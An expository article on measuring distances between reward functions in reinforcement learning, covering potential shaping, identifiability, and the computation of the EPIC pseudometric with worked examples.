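# Measuring the distance between reward functions: EPIC and its successors

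## Why reward functions are compared directly

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to earn a higher numerical score. The reward function is the rule that assigns the score. This rule is easy to write for chess, but nobody has managed to write one for driving considerately or answering a question helpfully, so engineers fit a reward function to human data instead. They then need to know how close the fitted function is to the one they wanted. They usually check by training an agent on the fitted function and watching what the agent does. A newer method computes a distance from the two reward functions themselves. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first such distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison).

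### States, policies and regret

At each moment the agent is in a state s and takes an action a, and the environment moves it to a next state s' with a probability that depends on s and a. One such step is a transition. The reward function R(s,a,s') gives every transition a number. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the sequence of states and actions that results from following it is a trajectory. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

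G = R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γR(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ²R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. J(π) is the expected return of policy π, and an optimal policy maximizes J.

Let R be the true reward and R̂ the learned reward, and let π* be an optimal policy for R and π̂ an optimal policy for R̂. The regret of using R̂ is J(π*) − J(π̂), where J(π) is the return of policy π under R. If the regret is zero, the errors in R̂ do not reduce the return, at least in the environment where the regret was measured.

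*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) surveys the kinds of data from which rewards are learned. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain an expert's demonstrations. In preference learning, people choose the better of two stretches of behaviour, and the reward is fitted so that its totals over the two stretches make their choices likely. Regression fits the reward directly to numerical labels on single transitions. Demonstrations leave the reward especially uncertain, because many different rewards explain the same expert behaviour.

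### Judging a reward by training on it

Gleave and colleagues use the name "rollout method" for the usual way of checking a learned reward function. An engineer trains a policy on the learned reward, runs it in the environment, and scores the resulting trajectories (the rollouts) with the true reward, or judges them by eye if no true reward exists.

Comparing reward functions by training policies on them is slow. Gleave and colleagues timed 25 comparisons among five reward functions in PointMass, a toy task in which the agent speeds up or slows down along a line. Training one policy took a little over 16 minutes, so training three for each reward function took more than four hours. EPIC took just under two hours at full precision, and a rougher version took 17 seconds. PointMass is about as small as continuous control tasks get, and training takes longer on larger ones.

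The rollout method also produces false negatives. Reinforcement learning often fails for reasons unrelated to the reward, and a good reward then yields a bad policy. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, point out that a failed rollout doesn't show whether reward learning or policy training went wrong. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), which introduced the DARD distance, is motivated by the same problem.

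False positives are the more worrying error because they let a bad reward through. Gleave and colleagues give an example in which an agent can reach three states. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward is highest for A, then C, then B. As long as A is within reach, the agent goes there and the regret is zero. If A is out of reach where the agent is deployed, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least. Comparing the learned rewards for B and C with the user's preferences would reveal the mistake, but no number of rollouts in the original environment would.

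Michaud and colleagues found a case of this kind. Their agent moved about a small grid and earned 1 for covering a goal block, which appeared in one of two corners. They trained a reward network by regression on the true reward, then tested it on altered images and found that it had learned roughly the rule "0 if a goal block is visible in the next state, 1 otherwise". This rule matches the true reward in the training environment because the agent hides the block when it stands on it. With goals in both corners, the outputs were badly wrong, at about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere. Policies trained on these outputs still earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues describe an environment in which this would no longer hold, where touching a certain object deletes all the goal blocks and the learned reward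 would lead the agent straight to that object.

Many researchers evaluate a learned reward by scoring the policy that trained alongside it, without training a fresh one. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested how misleading this can be. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they learned rewards from synthetic preference comparisons, froze each reward, and trained new policies on it from random starting weights. The more training the original policy had received between rounds of comparisons, the better it scored and the worse the new policies did. McKinney and colleagues suspect this happens because a well-trained policy supplies mostly high-reward behaviour to compare, so the reward network learns little about how an untrained policy should improve. The effect did not grow in the same way in their small tabular environments.

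Even when a reward function is tested by training a new policy on it, the result depends on how long the policy trains. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeated this retraining test on reward functions that its method had corrected. The new policies were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance fell when training ran for many more steps than the repair had used.

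Evaluating a reward function on a test set of held-out transitions or comparisons would avoid policy training. However, *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a good test score is evidence that the reward is accurate only on data like the test set. Optimising the reward takes the agent to other transitions, where the score does not guarantee that the reward is accurate.

### Distance between parameters

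A learned reward function is usually a neural network, and networks of the same design differ only in their parameters, or weights, which form a long list of numbers. One way to compare two such networks is to measure the distance between their lists. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) uses the squared distance between the learned and true parameters to measure how far a wrong model of human behaviour distorts the reward inferred from it. The paper avoids regret because a learned reward may be used in an environment nobody has seen yet, and some environments turn a small disagreement between two rewards into a large loss. Without knowledge of the environment, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan could not derive a bound on performance.

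Comparing rewards by their parameters does little harm in Hong and colleagues' experiments, because the parameter is a single meaningful number, such as the value of reaching a goal or the position of a landing pad. But they acknowledge that rewards "may not be smooth in their parameters", and they mention EPIC as a measure that doesn't require this smoothness.

For neural networks the assumption fails badly. Take a tiny network with two hidden units:

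f(x) = 5·max(0, x) − 2·max(0, −x)

Each unit has an inner weight and an outer weight, (1, 5) for one unit and (−1, −2) for the other, so the parameter list is 1, 5, −1, −2. Swapping the two units changes the list to −1, −2, 1, 5. The function stays the same, since the order of addition does not matter, but the two lists are about 10.3 apart. Zhao (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, surveys such rearrangements, and *Model Merging* (2026) gives their number as d₁! × … × d_L! for a network whose hidden layers have widths d₁, …, d_L. The reward networks that Gleave and colleagues trained had two hidden layers of 32 units, so there are (32!)², or about 7 × 10⁷⁰, ways to arrange the weights without changing the reward function.

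Training does not bring networks to the same weights either. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018) tracked three copies of an image classifier trained from different random starting weights. Their weights started far apart and moved further apart during training, even though their outputs were nearly the same at the start.

Two reward functions can also have similar parameters but lead to completely different behaviour. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives a one-parameter example in which an agent stands on a line and its reward is cx, where x is its position. The agent should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative, so c = 0.01 and c = −0.01 have opposite optimal policies even though they differ by only 0.02.

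Parameter distance is undefined for two networks with different architectures. If one has 32 units in a layer and the other has 64, their weights are lists of different lengths, and the entries in one don't correspond to entries in the other.

### Distance between reward values

Comparing the outputs of reward functions instead of their weights avoids the problems of permuted units and mismatched architectures. Skalse and colleagues also reject the natural candidate for this comparison, the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two rewards over all transitions.

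Suppose the earlier user, who prefers A to B to C, has a true reward R of 3 for arriving at A, 2 for B and 1 for C. The reward 100R ranks every pair of policies as R does, because it multiplies all returns by 100, yet its L2 distance from R is about 370. The reward −R reverses the ranking of all policies, but its distance from R is only about 7.5. L2 distance therefore places the exact opposite of what the user wants about fifty times closer to R than a harmless change of units. Opposite rewards can also be arbitrarily close to each other. The rewards 0.01R and −0.01R are only 0.07 apart, and the distance between εR and −εR approaches zero as ε does.

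Dividing each reward by its size before the comparison would fix this fault but would not deal with potential shaping, which adds terms to a reward that can change its values enormously without changing how it ranks policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, want the distance to be small if and only if optimising the learned reward in place of the true one would be safe.

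### Two kinds of smoothness

The word "smooth" has two meanings in this literature, and a method can be free of one assumption while relying on the other.

Measuring error by the distance between weights requires the reward function to be smooth in its parameters, meaning that a small change in the weights makes only a small change in the function. It also requires that similar functions have similar weights. EPIC and its successors require neither, because they use only the numbers a reward function returns. They therefore apply equally to a network, a lookup table and hand-written code.

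A reward function is smooth over states and actions if similar transitions receive similar rewards. This is a property of the function itself, regardless of how it is stored. Smoothness is usually formalized as the Lipschitz condition, which requires that, for some fixed constant L, the rewards of any two transitions differ by at most L times the distance between them. A reward that is 1 inside a target zone and 0 immediately outside it violates this condition for every L.

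Neither property implies the other. In a lookup table with one entry per state, the parameters are the rewards, so a small change in the parameters is a small change in the reward, but neighbouring states can have very different entries. Conversely, a reward that is 1 everywhere when a parameter θ is positive and −1 everywhere otherwise is constant across states but jumps as θ crosses zero. Gleave and colleagues assume the Lipschitz condition when they extend EPIC's guarantee about regret to continuous spaces. With finitely many states and actions, the condition always holds for some L.

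### Why regret is the yardstick

No useful reward distance can guarantee that two reward functions a small distance apart have similar optimal policies. Suppose an agent chooses at every step between two actions whose true rewards are 1.00 and 0.99, and a learned reward function assigns them 0.994 and 0.996. Neither value is off by more than 0.006, but the optimal policy switches from always taking the first action to always taking the second. A direct comparison of the policies would show total disagreement, even though the user loses only 0.01 per step. With γ = 0.99, that adds up to a regret of 1 out of a possible return of 100.

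*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that this holds in general. Wherever two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change to the reward can make either one the only optimal choice, so the optimal policy can jump. The optimal values change only gradually, because if two rewards differ by at most δ on every transition, the best return obtainable after any given action differs by at most δ/(1 − γ).

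Similar arithmetic gives a bound on regret. Changing the reward by at most δ per step changes the return of any fixed policy by at most δ/(1 − γ). Under the learned reward, π̂ does at least as well as π*. Switching to the true reward can raise the return of π* by at most δ/(1 − γ) and lower the return of π̂ by at most the same amount, so the regret is at most 2δ/(1 − γ). In the example, the bound is 1.2 and the actual regret was 1.

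This guarantee gives only limited support for using plain differences between reward values, because δ and the regret are both in units of reward, and those units are arbitrary. In the example of the reward cx, if the true c is 0.01 and the learned c is −0.01, the regret is small even though the policy is the worst one available. Similarly, the loss of 0.01 per step above is slight only if the agent had worse options, such as a third action worth 0. If the only choices are worth 1.00 and 0.99, the agent has lost as much as it could. A guarantee about regret is therefore most informative when it is relative to the range of returns that the environment allows.

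A second reason for care is that regret between two optimal policies in a single environment is a lenient test. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) orders measures of reward error from weak to strong and puts a measure of this sort at the weak end, because it requires only that the learned reward pick out the right best action. At the strong end are norms such as L2, which require the learned reward to capture the full structure of the reward. The learned order A, C, B passes the lenient test as long as A is reachable. To detect the error in this order, a distance must also limit regret in other environments or for policies other than the optimal ones.

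### Distances that may be zero

The distances in this field are pseudometrics. A pseudometric d is never negative and satisfies d(x,x) = 0, d(x,y) = d(y,x), and the triangle inequality d(x,z) ≤ d(x,y) + d(y,z). Unlike a metric, it can be zero between different objects. This is useful for reward functions because different rewards that rank all policies the same way, such as R and 100R, should be at distance zero.

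By the triangle inequality, if d(R₁,R₂) = 0, then R₁ and R₂ are equally far from every other reward, so it makes no difference which of them an engineer uses. A direct comparison needs the true reward R, which is seldom available outside benchmarks and may take considerable resources to query even there. Gleave and colleagues use the triangle inequality to work around this. The builder of a benchmark can query R a limited number of times and fit a stand-in R_P within a distance ε of it. Anyone who later measures d(R̂,R_P) then knows that d(R̂,R) is at most d(R̂,R_P) + ε.

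Even without a true reward or a trustworthy stand-in, a distance can be used to cluster learned rewards. Gleave and colleagues suggest that larger clusters are more likely to be right, since several methods reached a similar answer. This is weaker evidence, because methods that learn from the same flawed data can agree on the same mistake. Michaud and colleagues see the lack of a true reward as a reason to inspect the learned function itself, as they did with the doctored grid images.

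## Changes to a reward that leave behaviour unchanged

The simplest change that should not affect a distance is positive scaling, which replaces R with cR for some c > 0, as in the earlier example of 100R. A constant shift replaces R with R + k. If trajectories never end, this adds the same amount, k/(1 − γ), to every return, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

### Potential shaping

Potential shaping can change a reward much more drastically. It starts from a potential Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each state, and adds a discounted difference of potentials to every transition:

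R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced potential shaping as a way to guide an agent during training without changing the task. For example, if the potential rises as the agent nears its goal, each step towards it earns a bonus.

Over the first T steps of a trajectory, the added terms have the discounted sum

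[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on, leaving only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first of these terms shrinks to zero as T grows, so shaping changes the return of the whole trajectory by −Φ(s₀). The policy does not affect the starting state, so J'(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)] for every policy π. This derivation holds for any transition dynamics, so shaping does not change how policies rank in any environment.

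Suppose Φ is 100 at a state B and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.99. Entering B then adds 99 to the reward, and leaving on the next step subtracts 100, which discounts to 99 at the moment of entry. If the agent instead stays in B forever, it loses 1 per step, and those losses also discount to a total of 99.

Adding a constant k to every reward is the special case of potential shaping in which Φ equals k/(γ − 1) in every state. For k = 1 and γ = 0.99, the potential is −100 everywhere, and each transition gains −99 + 100 = 1. Every added reward around a cycle is then positive. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this possibility to correct the common claim that shaping adds no net reward around a cycle.

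If episodes end, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not vanish, and the agent may be able to influence it. The usual remedy is to require Φ = 0 at every terminal state. Constant shifts break this rule and can change behaviour in such tasks. For example, an agent that loses 1 per step until it leaves a maze will leave as fast as it can. If the reward for every step is raised by 2, the agent instead gains 1 per step for as long as it stays inside.

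### Why other additions are unsafe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added term F(s,a,s') is not potential shaping, then there are some dynamics and some reward R for which no optimal policy for R + F is optimal for R. One such term is a bonus of 1 for entering B with no penalty for leaving. An agent that shuttles between A and B collects the bonus every second step, which is worth about 50 at γ = 0.99, so it will pass up a single reward of 10 for finishing its task. Shaping with Φ(B) = 1 would give 0.99 on entry and subtract 1 on exit, so the round trip from A would earn nothing after discounting. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to additions that were not of the potential form.

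This converse assumes that nothing is known about the dynamics, so any state might lead directly to any other. An engineer usually knows more. In a grid, for example, the engineer may not know where the walls are but does know that the agent cannot jump across the map. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) proved in *Calculus on MDPs* that potential shaping is still the only safe addition under a much weaker assumption. They assume only that whenever a state can lead to two different next states, there are two different actions, one that might lead to each.

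Jenner and colleagues obtain this result by treating shaping as a gradient. A hiker's change in height depends only on where the walk starts and ends, and γΦ(s') − Φ(s) is a discounted version of such a height difference. The return corresponds to an integral along the path. A reward can therefore be pure shaping only if all two-step paths with the same start and end have the same discounted reward. This condition is also sufficient if any two transitions out of a state can continue to a common state.

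### Next-state redistribution

More changes are harmless if the dynamics are fixed. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, introduced next-state redistribution, which may change a reward in any way that preserves its mean for each state and action:

E[R₁(s,a,S')] = E[R₂(s,a,S')], where S' is the random next state

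If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 for each transition is equivalent to rewards of 5 and −3. Expected return depends only on the mean reward, which is 1 in both cases, so each policy's expected return is unchanged. Impossible transitions do not affect the mean, so their rewards can take any value.

Two rewards that differ only in this way can lead to opposite behaviour if the dynamics change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to go right lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, each with probability 1/3. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of these landings, while another gives −1 for the direct one and 2 for each diagonal. For moves to the left, each reward uses the same values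 with the signs reversed. Both rewards then average 1 for trying to go right and −1 for trying to go left, so they agree on the value of every action. But if the grid is not slippery and every move succeeds, the agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

The problem is general. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved that if the old and new dynamics differ at a state and action, redistribution under the old dynamics can give that state and action any expected reward under the new ones. The smaller the difference, the larger the changes to the reward must be. If the transition probabilities differ by about 0.001, changing the expected reward by 1 requires changes of the order of 1,000 on individual transitions. Limiting the size of rewards would therefore limit the damage from small changes in dynamics.

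Redistribution is impossible if rewards depend only on the state and action, because the reward can't vary with the next state. Shaping such rewards still depends on the dynamics, because it adds γE[Φ(S')] − Φ(s), and the expectation changes with the transition probabilities.

### Which rewards order all policies alike

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that, in a fixed environment, two rewards put all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and next-state redistribution. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that every state is reachable. The STARC distances are based on this result.

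The "if" direction follows from the arguments above. For the other direction, let d(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, and let r(s,a) be the expected reward for doing so. Then

J(π) = Σ d(s,a) r(s,a), summed over all states and actions

The return is thus a linear function of the visit counts. Two linear functions that rank all the visit counts in the same order can differ only by a positive factor and a constant, so J₂ = aJ₁ + b with a > 0. Scaling accounts for a and shaping for b. It remains to show, by counting dimensions, that rewards with identical returns differ only by shaping and redistribution.

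With |S| states and |A| actions, a reward function is a list of |S||A||S| numbers, one per transition, and so a point in a vector space with that many dimensions. Redistribution can add any list whose mean is zero for each state and action. These lists form a linear subspace of |S||A|(|S| − 1) dimensions, so |S||A| dimensions remain, one for the expected reward of each state and action. Shaping has one free number per state, so it removes another |S| dimensions and leaves |S|(|A| − 1).

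There are |S||A| visit counts, but each state imposes one equation, because the visits to a state must equal its starting probability plus γ times the expected arrivals from all states, including itself. This leaves |S||A| − |S| degrees of freedom, the same as the number of remaining dimensions of the reward. Each of those dimensions therefore affects how some policies compare, so no further additions to the reward are harmless.

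In a grid with 100 states and four actions, a reward function has 40,000 entries. Redistribution accounts for 39,600 dimensions and shaping for 100, so only 300 affect the ordering of policies. If the dynamics may change, only shaping is safe to discard, and 39,900 dimensions remain.

Scaling a reward by a positive constant moves it along a ray from the origin. This ray is not a subspace, because a subspace containing R would also contain −R, which orders policies in the opposite way. Once the harmless additions are removed, dividing each reward by its length places it on a sphere, with R and −R at opposite ends.

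Removing the harmless additions requires a rule, called a canonicalisation, that picks one reward from each set of equivalent rewards. Jenner and colleagues split every reward into a shaping term and a part orthogonal to all shaping terms. They keep the second part, which has the smallest L2 norm of any reward that shaping can produce from the original. EPIC and the STARC distances use their own formulas for canonicalisation.

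### Agreement in one environment or in all

Ordering all policies alike is a stricter condition than having the same optimal policies. The learned order A, C, B from the earlier example shares its best choice with the user's order A, B, C but reverses the other two. According to Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ in a given environment exactly when some function ψ of the state satisfies

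E[R₂(s,a,S') + γψ(S')] ≤ ψ(s)

with equality for the actions that are optimal under R₁ and for no others. Here ψ(s) is the best return obtainable from s under R₂. The rewards of all other actions can fall as low as one likes, in any order. This is a weak basis for a distance, since training often stops short of an optimal policy, and the ranking of imperfect policies then matters.

Scaling and shaping preserve the whole ordering of policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount. Gleave and colleagues therefore define two rewards as equivalent when they differ only by these two changes. This definition is slightly too strict for some pairs of rewards. Skalse and Abate give an example in which only one action in one state earns a reward, which is 1 if the agent stays there and 0.5 if it moves to a second state. Swapping the two values gives a reward that is not a scaled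 or shaped version of the first. Under any dynamics, however, both rewards favour taking that action as often as possible, so they always order policies alike. Two rewards differ only by scaling and shaping exactly when they meet a stronger condition, which is that they rank all probability distributions over trajectories from the same start alike, including distributions that no policy could produce.

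The distances aim at different forms of agreement:

| Distance | Differences that it should disregard | Agreement it aims at |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, SRRD | scaling and shaping | same optimal policies in every environment |
| DARD | scaling and shaping, judged with knowledge of the dynamics | same optimal policies, with attention to transitions that can occur |
| STARC | scaling, shaping and redistribution | same ordering of policies in one environment |
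| Trajectory rankings | whatever preserves the order of returns | same ordering of trajectories |

On the slippery grid, a STARC distance between the two rewards is zero, which is correct for that grid but badly misleading once the grid dries. EPIC gives them a nonzero distance, even for a user who will only ever use the rewards on the slippery grid.

Shaping is guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged in every environment only if the agent uses the same discount factor as the shaping. Suppose an agent can go to its destination directly or through a waypoint, and shaping with γ = 0.99 gives the waypoint a potential of 100 and all other states a potential of 0. The agent receives an extra 99 for reaching the waypoint and loses 100 on the next step, when it leaves. An agent with γ = 0.99 discounts that loss to 99, which cancels the bonus, but an agent with γ = 0.9 discounts it to 90,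 so the detour gains 9 and may become the better route.

### What the data can determine

If two rewards would produce the same data, no amount of that data can distinguish them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward are undetectable from each common source of data. One source they cover is demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational expert, who takes better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to exp(β × advantage). The advantage of an action is how much the return changes when the expert takes it instead of the best action, and β sets how reliably the expert chooses good actions.

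| Source, with unlimited data | Changes it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Policy of a Boltzmann-rational expert | shaping and redistribution |
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | shaping with zero potential at the start; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | rewards of impossible transitions |
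| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | shaping with equal potential at all starting states; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | at least the changes in the row above, and positive scaling |

Fragments are more informative than whole trajectories because shaping leaves a term γᵀΦ(s_T) at the end of a fragment, which affects the comparison. The result also relies on comparing fragments of different lengths, including a single transition with an empty fragment. If all fragments have the same length, adding a constant to the reward changes both returns by the same amount and leaves the comparison unchanged.

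Noise in people's choices helps because the error rate depends on how far apart two returns are. In the usual model, a person prefers the second of two fragments with probability exp(βG₂)/(exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)), where G₁ and G₂ are their returns. With β = 1, a fragment whose return is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose return is higher by 2 wins 88%, so one can infer the size of the gap from the error rate. If a person never erred, one could infer only which return was higher. This advantage depends on people making mistakes exactly as the model assumes.

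The order of returns alone may not determine the best policy. Suppose a safe action returns 2, and a gamble returns 3 or 0 with equal probability. The safe action is better on average. Raising the 3 to 10 keeps the three outcomes in the same order but makes the gamble better on average.

Demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational expert determine the reward except for shaping and redistribution. Skalse and Abate conclude that a learner with the correct model of the expert will recover the right ordering of policies in the environment where the demonstrations were given. The learned reward then has a STARC distance of zero from the true reward, but its EPIC distance may be above zero, because the demonstrations don't determine how the reward is divided among the possible next states.

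## How the EPIC distance is computed

EPIC removes the effects of potential shaping and positive scaling one at a time. It first converts each reward to a canonical form that is the same for every shaped version of that reward. It then measures the correlation between the two canonical forms, which does not depend on their scale.

### The canonical form

An engineer who wants to compare two rewards first chooses a distribution over states, D_S, and a distribution over actions, D_A. Let S and S' be independent random states from D_S, and let A be a random action from D_A. Write m(s) for E[R(s,A,S')], the average reward for leaving state s by a random action to a random next state, and write m̄ for E[m(S)], the average of m over states drawn from D_S. Gleave and colleagues define the canonical form of a reward R as

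C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γm̄

The terms γm(s') − m(s) are themselves potential shaping, with m as the potential. Canonicalisation therefore reshapes the reward so that, according to Gleave and colleagues' conference slides, the mean reward for leaving any state becomes zero.

Suppose we shape R with a potential Φ. Each unit of Φ(s) lowers both the transition's reward and m(s) by 1, and these effects cancel because the formula subtracts m(s). Each unit of Φ(s') raises the reward by γ and lowers m(s') by 1, and these effects cancel because the formula adds γm(s'). The averages also pick up multiples of the mean potential, E[Φ], which are the same for every transition. The last term, −γm̄, removes these multiples along with any constant added to the reward. The shaped reward therefore has the same canonical form as the original R for any choice of D_S and D_A, provided that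 S and S' come from the same distribution.

The random next state S' is drawn independently of the preceding state and action, so the formula does not depend on the environment's dynamics. Computing m(s) requires rewards for transitions from s to every state that D_S can produce, including transitions the agent cannot make. Gleave and colleagues accept this because a transition that is impossible in training may be possible in deployment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* objects that a learned reward is often inaccurate on such transitions, since nothing like them appeared in its training data.

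Although any D_S and D_A will remove shaping, a poor choice can let one bad reward value distort the whole canonical form. Suppose that the reward for going from state x to state x' by action u is off by λ. Gleave and colleagues proved that the correction added by canonicalisation then changes, on the worst-affected transition, by

λ(1 + γD_S(x)) · D_A(u) · D_S(x')

In a grid with 100 states, four actions, uniform distributions and γ = 0.99, this is about 0.0025λ. If half the weight of D_S were on x', it would be about 0.13λ, or fifty times as much, so broad distributions are safer.

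### The Pearson distance

The second step compares the canonical forms on transitions from a coverage distribution D. If ρ is the correlation between C(R_A) and C(R_B) over these transitions, the EPIC distance is their Pearson distance:

D_EPIC(R_A, R_B) = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not affect ρ, so R and 100R are at distance 0. The largest possible distance, 1, occurs when ρ = −1.

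Between these ends, the distance does not change linearly with the correlation. Correlations of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.5 give distances of 0.07, 0.22 and 0.5, and two uncorrelated rewards are 0.71 apart. A distance of 0.7 therefore means the rewards are roughly unrelated, and one well above that means they tend to conflict. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of methods in which language models write and revise reward code, checked this baseline on simulated robots. Random rewards had a typical distance of 0.65 from the benchmark's own reward on one set of tasks and 0.74 on another.

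The square root makes the distance satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose that R₁ and R₂ have a correlation of 0.5, as do R₂ and R₃, while R₁ and R₃ have a correlation of −0.5. Without the root, the distance from R₁ to R₃ would be 0.75, but the distances from R₁ to R₂ and from R₂ to R₃ would add up to only 0.5. With the root, the distance from R₁ to R₃ is 0.87, and the other two add up to 1.

Geometrically, shifting and scaling each canonical reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 makes it a point on a sphere, and the Pearson distance is half the straight-line distance between two such points. Opposite rewards are at opposite ends of the sphere, and uncorrelated ones are at right angles.

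EPIC is undefined for a reward that consists only of shaping, such as a constant reward. The canonical form of such a reward is zero on every transition, and correlation is undefined when one of the quantities does not vary.

Since neither step uses parameters or derivatives, researchers have applied EPIC to very different kinds of rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares Python programs with the benchmark's reward. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares the true reward with rewards from vision-language models, which process images and text. In one experiment in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the "true reward" was a set of human labels rather than a program. One of the researchers labelled images of a simulated humanoid by whether it was in the desired pose, and these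 labels were enough to compute a distance.

### A two-state example

In a simple example, the environment has two states, 1 and 2, the discount is γ = 0.9, and the distributions over all transitions are uniform. The reward R is 1 for arriving in state 2 and 0 for arriving in state 1. The average reward for moving to a random next state is 0.5 from either state, so m(1) = m(2) = m̄ = 0.5. The canonical form is then R − 0.5, which is 0.5 for arriving in state 2 and −0.5 for arriving in state 1.

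Now shape R with Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 1. The transitions 1→1, 1→2, 2→1 and 2→2 earn 0, 1.9, −1 and 0.9. The average reward for leaving state 1 is 0.95, the average for leaving state 2 is −0.05, and the overall average is 0.45. For the transition 1→2, the canonical value is

1.9 + 0.9 × (−0.05) − 0.95 − 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.5

The same calculation gives −0.5 for 1→1 and 2→1, and 0.5 for 2→2. These match the canonical values of R, so the distance between the two rewards is 0.

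The table compares R with several other rewards. The second-to-last column gives the Pearson distance without canonicalisation, to show how much that step changes the distance.

| Reward | 1→1 | 1→2 | 2→1 | 2→2 | Plain Pearson distance from R | EPIC distance from R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R: arriving in state 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R shaped with Φ(2) = 1 | 0 | 1.9 | −1 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0 |
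| R shaped with Φ(2) = −10 | 0 | −8 | 10 | 2 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Leaving state 2 or staying in it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Changing state | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| −R | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

With Φ(2) = −10, the shaped reward looks almost like the opposite of R, since it gives −8 for entering state 2 and +10 for leaving it. Yet the best policy is still to go to state 2 and stay there. Comparing the rewards after canonicalisation reveals this agreement, which a plain correlation badly understates.

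The fourth reward function gives a reward of 1 whenever a step begins in state 2, whereas R gives its reward when a step ends there. Their lists of values are uncorrelated, but both functions reward the same visits, one step apart. Their canonical forms differ only by a factor of 0.9, so the EPIC distance between them is 0.

A reward for changing state calls for different behaviour from R, because the agent should move back and forth forever. This reward matches R on 1→1 and 1→2 and differs on 2→1 and 2→2. The correlation is 0, so the distance is 0.71. Negating R flips the sign of every canonical value and gives a distance of 1.

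Canonicalising R only subtracted its mean. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* proves that the same is true for every reward that depends only on the next state. Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change its correlation with another, so for such rewards one can skip canonicalisation and take the Pearson distance between the raw rewards.

The same paper derives a formula for the correlation when the true reward is 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere. The correlation equals the average learned reward in goal states minus the average in other states, multiplied by the standard deviation of the true reward and divided by that of the learned reward. If 20% of the sampled states are goals, the true reward has a standard deviation of 0.4. A learned reward that averages one of its own standard deviations higher in goal states than in other states then has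 a correlation of 0.4 with the true reward and an EPIC distance of 0.55 from it. A gap of two standard deviations would reduce the distance to 0.32.

*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses this shortcut to score predictions of how far an agent has progressed in a task, and averages the distances over trajectories. The shortcut may fail here because the predictors take past observations and actions as input. If their outputs depend on more than the current state, the plain Pearson distance no longer removes shaping.

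### Estimating the distance from samples

With a small table of states and actions, one can compute all the averages exactly. For larger environments, Gleave and colleagues estimate them as follows:

1. Draw N_V transitions (s,a,s') from the coverage distribution.
2. Draw N_M pairs (x,u), where x is a state from D_S and u is an action from D_A.
3. For each transition, compute R(s,a,s') plus γ times the mean of R(s',u,x), minus the mean of R(s,u,x), taking both means over all the pairs.
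4. Do the same for the other reward function, using the same samples, and compute the Pearson distance between the two lists of N_V values.

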